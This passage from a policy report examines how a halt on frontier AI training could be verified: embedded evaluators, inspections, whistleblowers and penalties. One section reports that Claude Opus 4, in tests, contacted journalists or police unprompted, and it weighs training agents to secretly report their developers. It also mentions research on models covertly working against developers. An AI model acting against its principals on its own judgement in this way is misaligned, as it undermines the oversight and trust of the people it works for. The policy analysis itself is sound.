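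METR had already worked at Anthropic under different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that they rested partly on redacted material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw internal data on training computation and headcount. METR used these data to study how fast the company's models were improving, but an investigator looking for a hidden training run would want them too.

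OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject:

- Apollo has six people there for four months to study whether models might covertly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
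- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

None of these projects was set up to find concealed training. Amodei's idea of verifying promises to slow down comes closest, but the work that has followed covers risks from models the evaluators already know about. For example, METR's team at OpenAI can set its own priorities within the selected run, but that gives it no way to learn whether OpenAI has another run elsewhere.

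In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

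Auditors checking compliance with a halt could find those messages more useful than the code. The more staff use a secret model in their research, the more likely someone is to mention it in a message. A company could limit the model to a few trusted people, but would then get less use out of it.

### Who can redact or delay a report

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish something it heard from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the project.

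OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings first. This makes sense for a security flaw, since early publication helps attackers, but a six-week delay would give the company enough time to finish a banned run.

A halt could avoid most of this by separating the public report from the official one. Evaluators would immediately send the authority everything, unredacted, and the company could argue afterwards about what the public should read. Evaluators would also need a legal right to be at the company. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners,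 but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't make them leave. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Several proposals from 2026 would make the work more systematic. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is similar to the short tests that outside groups already do, and the highest involves continuous checks meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* would have developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or disprove.

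Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, thinks much of this talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies don't make standardised claims about safety and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Her objection is weaker for a halt on training, because "We did no run above 10^24 operations" is a definite claim, and an auditor with the right records could show that it was false.

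### Inspectors who can open the door

Inspectors can visit a company uninvited, as European competition officials already do when they suspect a cartel. They arrive without warning, copy files and can seal a room overnight. In 2008 the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million after inspectors found a broken seal on a room where they had stored documents.

American law allows something similar, although the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that a business can generally insist on a warrant before a safety inspection. Inspectors can get a warrant without evidence that the business has broken the law if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan, such as a random draw. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so inspectors enforcing a halt could still arrive unannounced at registered data centres.

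The MIRI draft addresses suspicions between states through challenge inspections, in which one government asks for an inspection of a particular place in another country. Scher and colleagues list these inspections among the methods for locating chips, along with supply-chain tracking, reporting requirements, power monitoring and intelligence work.

The best-known model is Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member can request an inspection of any site, declared or not, on another member's territory. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The convention doesn't let the accused state refuse, but the American law that implements it lets the president deny an inspection on national security grounds.

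Two of the convention's rules would be a bad fit for AI. The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which can add up to five days. A cluster of 758 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit on post-training in about four days, so a company could start a forbidden run when the notice arrived and finish before inspectors got in. Inspectors can watch the vehicles that leave the site in the meantime, but the company could send the trained model out over a network.

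The convention also lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment and logging off computers. These protections make sense at a chemical plant, where inspectors can still take samples from the tanks, but in a data centre they could hide most of the evidence, because it is on the computers.

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention, even though its members have accused each other of serious violations. The convention's staff carry out routine inspections of more than 200 declared industrial sites in a normal year. A challenge, however, is an open accusation. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence to support it, and may turn out to be wrong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials and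 American experts searched the ship and found none. China demanded an apology, which the United States refused to give.

Challenge inspections might be more common under a halt, because the suspect would often be a company. A government that wanted to comply could agree to the search, or do it itself, without admitting that it had cheated. But if every request still led to a diplomatic quarrel, officials would save them for the largest cases and might not make one over a run that used a few hundred chips.

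### The odds of arriving at the right time

Suppose inspectors visit a registered data centre every 90 days, and a company starts a 39-day run there without regard to the schedule. Inspectors will visit during the run if it starts in the 39 days before a visit, so the chance of a visit during the run is 39 divided by 90, or about 43%.

A company that knew the schedule could start the day after a visit and finish seven weeks before the next one. Unpredictable visits prevent this. If a visit is equally likely on every day, whatever the date of the last one, and the average gap is 90 days, the chance of at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−39/90), or about 35%. That is lower than the 43% for evenly spaced visits, because random visits sometimes come close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. The table gives the chances for other intervals.

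| Average gap between visits | Fixed dates, company ignores them | Fixed dates, company plans around them | Unpredictable dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 43% | 0% | 35% |
| 60 days | 65% | 0% | 48% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 14 days | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Inspections on fixed dates work better than surprise inspections once the gap between visits is shorter than the training run, because at least one visit must then fall during the run. But the company can shorten the run by using more chips, so no fixed interval is safe for long. A four-day post-training run would coincide with a quarterly visit only about 4% of the time.

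A visit during the run doesn't guarantee discovery either. Developers can stop a run and restart it later, so even a day's warning helps the company hide it. If inspectors recognised a run in progress half the time, the 43% would fall to about 22%.

Inspection dates matter less if the site keeps records that the company can't rewrite, along the lines of the technical reruns described earlier. An inspector who comes once a quarter can then review the whole quarter's work, but would find the run too late to stop it. In the example, a company that started the run just after a visit would have the finished model for 51 days before the next visit.

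### Inspectors who stay

Inspectors who stay at a site would be present for every run there. They would also get to know the place and might notice a locked room or a team that never seemed to have anything to do.

Inspections would require a considerable staff. Suppose a country has 300 registered sites. If four inspectors spend two days at each site every 90 days, the visits take about 9,700 working days a year, which is the work of roughly 50 full-time inspectors, not counting travel and reports. Keeping two resident inspectors at every site would require 600. A government could station residents only at the largest sites, but a banned run needs so few chips that a company could carry it out at a smaller one.

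Resident inspectors can also miss problems, or see them and fail to act. The main American regulator of national banks keeps examiners permanently inside the largest ones, including Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In a 2017 review, the regulator concluded that it hadn't acted in time, although its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about the sales practices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years, partly to stop them from getting too close to the people they inspect.

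### Sites that aren't on the list

These odds apply only to sites that the inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research complex near Baghdad, to check the material that Iraq had declared. Iraq was running part of a secret weapons programme in buildings at the complex that these visits didn't include. The inspectors learned of the programme only after the war.

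A company would have fewer ways to hide a site than Iraq did, but it would need much less space. The 758 H100s would fill about 95 standard servers, which would fit in one large room and use about as much electricity as 900 American homes. Many ordinary factories use that much too.

More inspections alone wouldn't solve this. In a second experiment alongside the Gujarat audit trial, Duflo and colleagues more than doubled inspections at a random set of plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator cited those plants for more violations but found no more of the extreme polluters, and average emissions didn't fall significantly. Officials had already been using what they knew to choose where to go, so the extra random visits added little. An AI inspectorate would likewise need some of its staff to follow leads instead of working through a list.

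American law also makes unlisted sites harder to enter. A neutral inspection plan can justify a warrant for a registered data centre, but no such plan would cover a seemingly ordinary warehouse full of chips. To get a warrant for the warehouse, officials would need specific evidence from somebody who had seen part of the project, such as a chip seller, an electricity supplier, a bank or an employee of the company.

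## Would employees report a secret training run?

Officials who want a warrant to search an ordinary-looking warehouse need a witness, and the best one is often someone who works there. Even a small secret project needs people to set up the training, keep the chips running, sign contracts and pay the electricity bill. Some of them also know things that meters don't record, such as which model the run started from and who ordered it.

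### Who would know what

Hundreds of people work on the largest models. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. The companies counted in different ways and probably left out most suppliers and data-centre staff. A banned run of 10^24 operations is much smaller and can repeat known methods, so a few dozen people might be enough to carry it out.

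Most employees would see only part of a secret training run. The researchers know what the model is for. A cluster engineer can see that one job has occupied 758 chips for a month, but may not know whether anyone approved it. An accountant sees rent going to an unfamiliar company, and a security guard knows about a room missing from the official register. Several of these people may work for contractors, and only the researchers and a few executives would necessarily realise that the run was a crime.

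### What a useful report takes

Employees can't report a violation unless they recognise it. Exemptions make this harder, because an executive can tell engineers that officials have approved the run, and the engineers may have no way to check. Publishing permits would help, and so would letting employees confidentially look up what their employer has declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that companies should also submit regular statements that they are doing no banned research, signed by perhaps five employees from different divisions. A cheating company would then need five signers who either didn't know about the project or were willing to lie in writing.

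The report also has to contain something officials can check. The name of the job, its dates and the location of the chips would be enough for an inspector to start comparing the employee's account with the site's records, so the employee wouldn't need to copy any files.

Then the employee needs a safe way to pass this on. New York's attorney general already accepts anonymous complaints through a secure portal, and in September 2026 invited AI workers to use it, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). But an anonymous report gives little protection if only twelve people knew the secret. Inspectors could interview all the technical staff privately, for the same length of time, so that nobody stood out for having talked to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for reporting channels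 that would withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that governments could set up whistleblower programmes in less than a year.

Finally, somebody has to act on the report in time. At Wirecard, an in-house lawyer in Singapore named Pav Gill began investigating suspicious accounts in 2018, after colleagues came to him. He left under pressure that year, and his documents reached the Financial Times, which began reporting on them in January 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares, and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The company didn't collapse until June 2020.

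Chip controls have had similar delays. In a case Lawfare describes, the research firm TechInsights told the chip manufacturer TSMC about a violation, and TSMC informed the US authorities. By then, millions of chips had gone to China. A 39-day training run leaves much less time to respond. The European Union's whistleblower directive gives authorities three months, or six in justified cases, to tell whistleblowers what they have done about a report. Authorities can act sooner, but a halt would need a deadline of days.

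### The odds that somebody talks

Suppose 300 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one report is about 95%. With 30 people, it is about 26%. The table also gives the chances if the report has to arrive during a 39-day run, or if each person has only a 0.1% chance per year of reporting.

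| People who know | Report within a year, 1% each | Report within 39 days, 1% a year each | Report within a year, 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 28% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 1% |

Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a finished run than to stop one. A late report is still useful, since the company presumably wants to use the model for years, and the people using it will still know about it. But by then the company may have copied the model or learned from it.

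The 95% figure also depends heavily on employees deciding independently. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone on the project thinks it is justified, perhaps because they believe a rival is cheating, in which case nobody reports it. Otherwise, each person has a 2% chance of reporting it. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 300 people reports the project falls to about 50%, and adding another 300 people would hardly raise it.

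Colleagues at an AI company have many of the same reasons to stay silent. Their shares would all lose value if the authorities punished the company, and they have all seen what happened to the last person who complained. Managers can also staff the run with people they trust and tell everyone else a cover story. One person's report may encourage others to confirm it, but someone still has to report first.

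### What corporate fraud suggests

Nobody has measured how likely an AI researcher is to report a secret training run. The closest large body of evidence is about corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied more than 200 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 6%.

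Those percentages leave out the frauds that nobody found. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times. They compared former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, with other companies. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients all had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, so more of their frauds should have come out.

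If employees expose 19% of that third, they expose about 6% of all large frauds. If 30 people know about a typical fraud, each of them would have about a 0.2% chance of reporting it over the fraud's whole life, which is well below 1% a year. The number 30 is a guess, and some employees would have come forward later if somebody else hadn't exposed the fraud first. Still, the estimate is a reason to take the last column of the table more seriously than the first.

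AI staff might be more willing to talk than accountants. Many of them think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. But a company that planned to break a halt would probably keep people like that off the project.

### Paying for reports

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In the 2009 version of their paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, and American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. In the 2007 version,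 they found no sign that the rewards had increased frivolous lawsuits.

In 2010, Congress told the SEC to set up its own reward programme. The agency pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when a tip leads to more than $1 million in sanctions, and according to Scher it has paid out over $2 billion. The programme may also prevent some fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly facing the threat of paid whistleblowers with companies that already faced a similar threat under state law, and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. For a halt, this deterrent might be worth more than the tips, because inspectors don't need to find a secret run that an executive has cancelled for fear of being reported.

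Rewards have to make up for what people expect to lose. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. AI staff often also have a lot of money at stake. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

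An employee who expected to lose $2 million in shares would need a fine of $20 million to break even on a 10% reward. If the employee thought a report had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a fine, the fine would have to be $200 million. Payment can also take years, and the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the SEC programme, is campaigning against the programme's "crippling delays". A public fund could instead pay a fixed sum soon after inspectors confirmed a violation. That would also work if the punishment was prison or the closure of the company, which might leave no fine to share.

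Protection against retaliation is harder to guarantee than a payment. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and neither can a colleague deciding whether to speak up.

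### What the law protects

A halt would remove one of the main problems with present whistleblower law by making the training illegal. No general federal law protects whistleblowers in American private companies, and most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts. That limit was one of the complaints in the 2024 letter, because the dangers it described weren't illegal. California's labour code, for example, protects employees who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of state or federal law, so it would cover reports of a banned run as soon as Congress wrote the halt into federal law.

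The newer measures would each cover only part of what a halt needs.

| Measure | Status | Breach of a halt | Contractors | Staff abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Only in narrow cases | Not covered | Doubtful |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Still a bill in October 2026 | Covered if the halt is federal law | Covered in the 2026 version | Doubtful |
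| EU whistleblower directive | Has applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Covered only if the EU extends it to the halt | Covered | Covered if EU authorities can act against the employer |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act (US) | Passed the Senate in May 2026 | Covered only if someone broke export controls | Can get rewards | Can get rewards |

SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, protects employees who report a violation of the law itself or a "catastrophic" danger, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A training run that merely exceeded a limit might be neither. The law also applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower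 Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed which employees were eligible. The final text covers those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most cluster engineers and accountants.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is much broader. It would protect employees who report any violation of federal law in developing or using AI, or a substantial and specific danger that isn't illegal. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill has been in a Senate committee since May 2025. In June 2026 its sponsors, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill that also covered contractors.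 The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of that bill in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The EU's whistleblower directive already covers more people: employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants. The AI Act extends it to people who report violations of that Act. But the AI Act exempts work done before a model's release, so a company that trained a secret model and kept it for itself might not violate the Act. To protect people who report it, the EU would need to add the halt to the laws the directive covers.

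The chip bill is the only one of the four that offers rewards. It would pay informants 10% to 30% of fines above $1 million for export violations, and people who aren't US citizens could claim, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version unanimously and sent it to the House, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* from Senator Mike Rounds' office, but no final vote appears to have followed. IAPS's *Issue Brief* notes that many smugglers are small resellers in places like Singapore or Malaysia, and that the informant gets nothing if the US government can't collect a fine from them. A shell company that rented chips for a banned run would cause the same problem, unless the authority could fine the developer behind it.

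The SEC has paid large rewards to whistleblowers living in other countries, but US law may not protect them from retaliation. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer for Siemens in China, who said the company had dismissed him for reporting suspected bribery. The court held that the SEC programme's protection against retaliation didn't apply outside the United States. An engineer at a foreign subsidiary could be in the same position unless the halt's rules explicitly protected overseas staff.

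Employees can also lose protection by telling the wrong person, as Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC programme's protection applied only to people who had reported to the SEC, so it didn't help an executive who had gone to his own managers. Many honest employees would first ask a manager whether a training run had approval. If a halt protected them only after they contacted an inspector, they could face retaliation for asking.

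### False reports and trade secrets

Any reward programme attracts many useless tips. In the year to September 2023, the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and gave awards to 68 people, although most of those awards were for tips from earlier years. An AI authority would watch far fewer companies, and a tip that named a cluster and a date would be fairly quick to check.

If an accusation alone could shut down a data centre, a competitor or an angry former employee could cause an expensive outage with a false report. The authority could instead freeze only the suspicious job, since pausing one training run for a day would cost an innocent company much less than cutting off its customers. The EU directive sensibly protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported and penalises those who knowingly reported something false.

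Companies would also worry about employees giving away their secrets. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, if they do it solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The Act doesn't mention foreign or international officials, so an American engineer who sent code to a joint body with Chinese inspectors could face a lawsuit from the company and perhaps a criminal investigation.

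When a company violates the halt, the simplest option is for employees to report it to their own government, which can investigate and share its conclusion without sharing the code. This works because that government wants the halt to succeed. An employee in a country outside the halt has no such authority to report to, and may have to leave the country to be safe. Scher and colleagues include asylum for whistleblowers in their draft treaty, and Scher's 2026 paper suggests extending it to their families.

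### When fewer people need to know

AI systems are taking over some of the work that would otherwise require people, who could report a secret training run. By August 2026, they were already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision. A generous assumption is that each person who understood a secret project would have a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If automation cut the number of those people from 30 to 10, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 26% to about 10%. The company could also vet 10 people more carefully than 30 and pay each of them more to keep quiet.

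Automation does less to replace the people who install servers, repair cooling systems, guard buildings and pay suppliers. They may know nothing about AI, so the authority would have to tell them what to look for and whom to call. Protecting contractors by law becomes more important as the number of researchers falls.

Scher thinks automation makes verification harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. A government could hardly record everything an engineer says, but it could require companies to keep complete logs of what their AI agents do and let inspectors search them. Those logs might be better evidence than a person's memory, though they wouldn't help with an undeclared copy running on hidden chips.

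### Should AI models report their developers?

An AI agent that writes the training code and starts the jobs has access to much of the evidence an inspector would want. Developers could train such agents to alert an authority to signs of a banned run.

Some models have already reported apparent wrongdoing without anyone asking them to. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in tests that gave it access to email and instructions to act boldly, sometimes contacted journalists or the police. The company has since tried to discourage this. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 accepts that such reports could be justified in principle. But it says Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet and society has no arrangements for handling them, so for now Claude should "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing".

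The case for having AI agents report secret training runs gets stronger as AI does more of the work, because automation would otherwise remove human witnesses without replacing them. Unlike an employee, an AI agent has no shares to lose and no family to support. If the law required developers to build in such reporting, no single developer would have to worry that its customers might switch to a rival whose product doesn't report.

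False reports are a serious obstacle. Suppose AI agents complete 100 million tasks a year at companies covered by a halt. If they wrongly reported one task in a million, officials would get 100 false reports a year, which a small office could handle. At one in 10,000, officials would get 10,000, and the few real reports could easily get lost among them. People could also deceive the agents, for instance by feeding them forged documents to get a competitor into trouble.

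If one copy of a model fails to recognise a disguised training run, every other copy is likely to fail in the same way, so a thousand copies would not provide a thousand independent checks. The developer could also train the model not to report, disconnect it from the network or use an older model that never had the reporting behaviour. But removing the behaviour would involve a few people who would wonder why the company wanted it removed.

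Training models to secretly report their developers might also encourage them to act on their own judgement against the wishes of the people in charge, a tendency that many supporters of a halt fear in AI systems. An openly declared rule that named one approved recipient for reports would be less worrying than a general instruction to do good, but the model would still have to decide when the rule applied.

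A more modest option is for AI models to refuse to help with a banned run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that states could agree on specifications under which models won't help anyone violate a treaty, then re-run part of the training to check that developers followed them. A mistaken refusal wastes some of a user's time, which is less harmful than sending confidential files to the police by mistake. A company whose best models refused to work on a banned run could use weaker or altered models, or give the work back to human engineers, who might report it.

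## Would penalties deter a company, and would its government impose them?

If an engineer or an inspector exposes a secret training run, the company's government still has to punish someone for it. Executives who are thinking of breaking a halt will estimate the punishment, compare it with what they could gain, and consider whether their government would actually impose it.

### How large a penalty has to be

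The standard economic model of the decision to break the law is in Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article. Gary Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money lawfully. For a company that considers only its expected profit, a penalty deters if the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the law.

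Suppose a secret model would earn a company $10 billion more than it could make lawfully, and the company sees a 30% chance of being punished. To deter it, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion divided by 0.3, or about $33 billion. This assumes the company keeps the $10 billion even if caught. If the authorities can also confiscate that money, a smaller fine is enough.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the company keeps the gain | Fine needed if it also loses the gain |
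|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 30% | $33 billion | $23 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |

If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the run, prosecutors have an 80% chance of proving it, and the government is 75% likely to impose the full penalty, the overall chance of punishment is 30%. If the government is only 25% likely to impose the full penalty, the overall chance drops to 10% and the fine needed to deter the company triples, even though inspectors are just as likely to find the run.

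Harsh penalties may not make up for weak inspections, though governments may be tempted to rely on them because threats cost less than inspectors. In Becker's model, harsher penalties can substitute for inspections if offenders care only about the average outcome. But he cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, including robbery and burglary, in which a higher chance of conviction usually reduced crime more than an equal percentage increase in punishment. In the model, this means that the offenders liked taking risks. These studies are weak evidence about AI executives, but an executive who bets a company on a secret breakthrough may have a similar attitude to risk.

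### Why fines fail, and why timing matters

A fine can't take more than a company has, so if a start-up is worth $4 billion, as Manus was in October 2026, a $33 billion fine would deter its owners no more than a $4 billion one. At a 30% chance of punishment, either fine would cost them $1.2 billion on average.

Fines also fail to deter a company that expects its model to give it decisive power over rivals or even governments. Its executives might value that power above anything a court could take from them. They might also assume that nobody could punish them if the project succeeded, so they would expect punishment only if it failed.

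Catching the run before it ends avoids much of this problem. An unfinished model may be worth little, even though the company has already paid for the chips and staff. Once the run is complete, the company can copy the model and start using it, and its government may decide the model is too useful to destroy.

Export-control cases have taken much longer than the 39 days needed for a banned training run on 758 H100s. The American company Seagate sold about $1.1 billion of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei between August 2020 and September 2021. It agreed to pay a $300 million penalty in April 2023, 19 months after the last sale.

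### What export violators have paid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the Seagate penalty was more than twice what it estimated the company had made in profit on the sales. By Becker's arithmetic, a penalty of exactly twice the gain deters a company only if it thinks the chance of being punished is at least 50%. Seagate could also pay in instalments over five years.

Other penalties have varied widely. In July 2025 the software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales of chip-design technology to a Chinese military university. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* mentions a $1.5 million settlement in January 2026 with a European company that had unlawfully transferred chip-making items. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, describes a surge of penalties in early 2026, nearly all over sales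 to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

The formula behind these fines would work poorly for a halt. The maximum civil penalty for a large export violation is twice the value of the transaction, as it is under the Iran sanctions. Under that formula, a company that rented $2.1 million of computing power for a banned run would face a fine of at most $4.2 million. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue for the most serious violations. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $700 million, still far below the $33 billion in the example.

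### Prison, dissolution and other tools

Fines mostly hurt shareholders, while the executives who ordered the run might keep their salaries and reputations. Prison threatens the people who make the decision. Becker points out that a sentence of a given length costs more to someone who could earn more outside, as AI executives certainly could. The threat is weaker when those executives are abroad. After the diesel scandal, an American court sentenced a Volkswagen manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years, but US agents could arrest him only because he was on holiday in Florida. Volkswagen's former chief executive stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States.

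Dissolving a company punishes many people who did nothing wrong. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002, about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm was left. Dissolution also lets somebody else buy the company's chips and models and hire its skilled team. If dissolution is the penalty for every violation, a company that has slightly exceeded the limit has no reason to stop there, so a halt needs smaller penalties for smaller violations.

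Cutting off a company's chips and cloud access is quicker because officials can do it without a criminal trial. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within four weeks, ZTE said its main operations had stopped. An AI developer would depend just as heavily on its suppliers for new chips, but a cut-off wouldn't stop it from using the chips it already owned unless officials also seized them or shut them down.

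Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. This penalty works if the company obeys, but officials can't easily prove that no copy survives. Exclusion from markets does little to a laboratory with no customers, but it hurts a company with a large lawful business, which could lose far more revenue than a secret model was likely to bring in.

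### The Sanders and Casar penalties

The bill from Sanders and Casar would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison, which its sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The penalties would also apply to attempts, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for a finished model. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. The department might be able to threaten that charter in cases that didn't justify dissolution.

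Critics mainly object that these penalties would cover too much conduct. Reason points out that the bill defines a "precursor" trait as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, although Casar has cited the bill to explain how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work. Marcus thinks the bill is naive about how hard it is to measure AI abilities. He prefers a rule that would give companies a lawful way to build more powerful systems once they had proved to an independent authority that they could control them.

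When the limit is clear, punishing recklessness makes sense, because executives could otherwise avoid guilt by not asking how many operations their engineers had used. Punishing recklessness is much harsher when nobody can tell in advance which traits a model will have, because an engineer could face 20 years in prison for underestimating a model that the company had trained openly. Becker notes that judges and juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is very severe, so harsh penalties for a vague offence could even make punishment less likely. A halt based on FLOP would avoid part of this problem.

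### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities break up cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices, by promising immunity to the first member to confess and help convict the others. The US Justice Department has had such a programme since 1978, but in its early years it received about one application a year. In 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first qualifying company if no investigation had begun, and extended it to staff who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month.

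The economist Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that discoveries of cartels rose around the time of the 1993 change and then fell below their earlier level. This pattern is consistent with the programme first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

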